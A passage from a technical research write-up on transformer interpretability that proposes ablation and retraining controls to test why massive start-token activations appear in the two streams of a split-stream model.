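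A different division could help identify the function. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) built small models, with 29 million parameters, in which attention writes to one stream and the feed-forward blocks write to another. Both streams supply the queries and keys, but only the attention stream supplies the values. This design is meant to make the computation easier to interpret. Removing the attention stream after training raised the loss by 36 percent, and removing the feed-forward stream raised it by 9.5 percent.

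In LLaMA2-7B, a feed-forward block writes the massive activations, which then fix both the key and the value of the start token. In Kerce and Fox's design, a large activation from a feed-forward block could still produce a constant key but could not directly affect the value. If a feed-forward block still produced one, the need for a constant key would be enough to explain it. If the large activation appeared in the attention stream instead, the model would probably need a constant value as well.

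### Controls for the split-stream test

The simplest control, which needs no new training, is to set dimension 22 to zero on the start token in $C$ alone in the trained split model and measure the change in loss. The loss on the second token should be scored separately, because that token's prediction is the only one the start token's readout affects directly. If the loss rises only there, the outlier in $C$ serves at most the readout. If it rises at later positions, the layers must be using the outlier through $\mu_l$. If it rises nowhere, the outlier in $C$ is an unused leftover.

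A fuller version of the test could follow *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), which removes two streams of a multi-stream model, restores one from a saved copy, and measures how much of the original prediction returns. The weights that mix the streams stay frozen at their original values, so the model cannot compensate by mixing them differently. In Ledger Residuals, the test would remove dimension 22 on the start token from both streams and then restore it in one. If the outlier mainly serves attention, restoring it in $D$ should repair nearly all the damage, and restoring it in $C$ should repair little. For comparison, the test should also remove another dimension with similarly large values, since most random dimensions hold only small ones.

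To distinguish copying from rebuilding, one has to train the model again without an easy path for copies. Blocking dimension 22 in $P$ would not be enough, since another seed would use another dimension. A better way is to start $P$ as a random rotation instead of the identity. A rotation preserves the length of a vector but spreads a single large entry over many dimensions. An outlier copied from $D$ would then make the start token's vector in $C$ long without making any one dimension stand out. If a single dimension came to dominate anyway, training would have rebuilt the outlier for a reason that belongs to $C$. (The part of $D$ that the model decodes early in training would need the same rotation, so that the two parts still match.)

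Another run should decode from $C$ alone from the first step, so that $D$ does not have a double role early in training. If the outlier in $D$ then disappeared, the two-jobs view would regain much of its support.

The most useful addition would be explicit attention biases. The basic comparison would need only four models, a standard transformer and a split one, each with and without the biases. Each model should train with at least three seeds, on enough text for the standard model to develop a clear massive activation. Because biases alone did not remove massive activations from a 1-billion-parameter Llama-style model, a second set of runs should use gated attention instead.

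The attention-bias view predicts that the start-token outlier will vanish from both streams, whether or not the model has a separate readout. The rescaling view predicts that a residual sink will remain on most tokens. If the start-token outlier vanished from $D$ but stayed in $C$, copying could not explain why it stayed, and the readout itself would have to depend on it. If the outlier stayed in both streams even though the heads no longer used the start token as a sink, that would be evidence against the attention-bias view. It would also be evidence against the gradient-regulation view, because few gradients would then collect on the start token.
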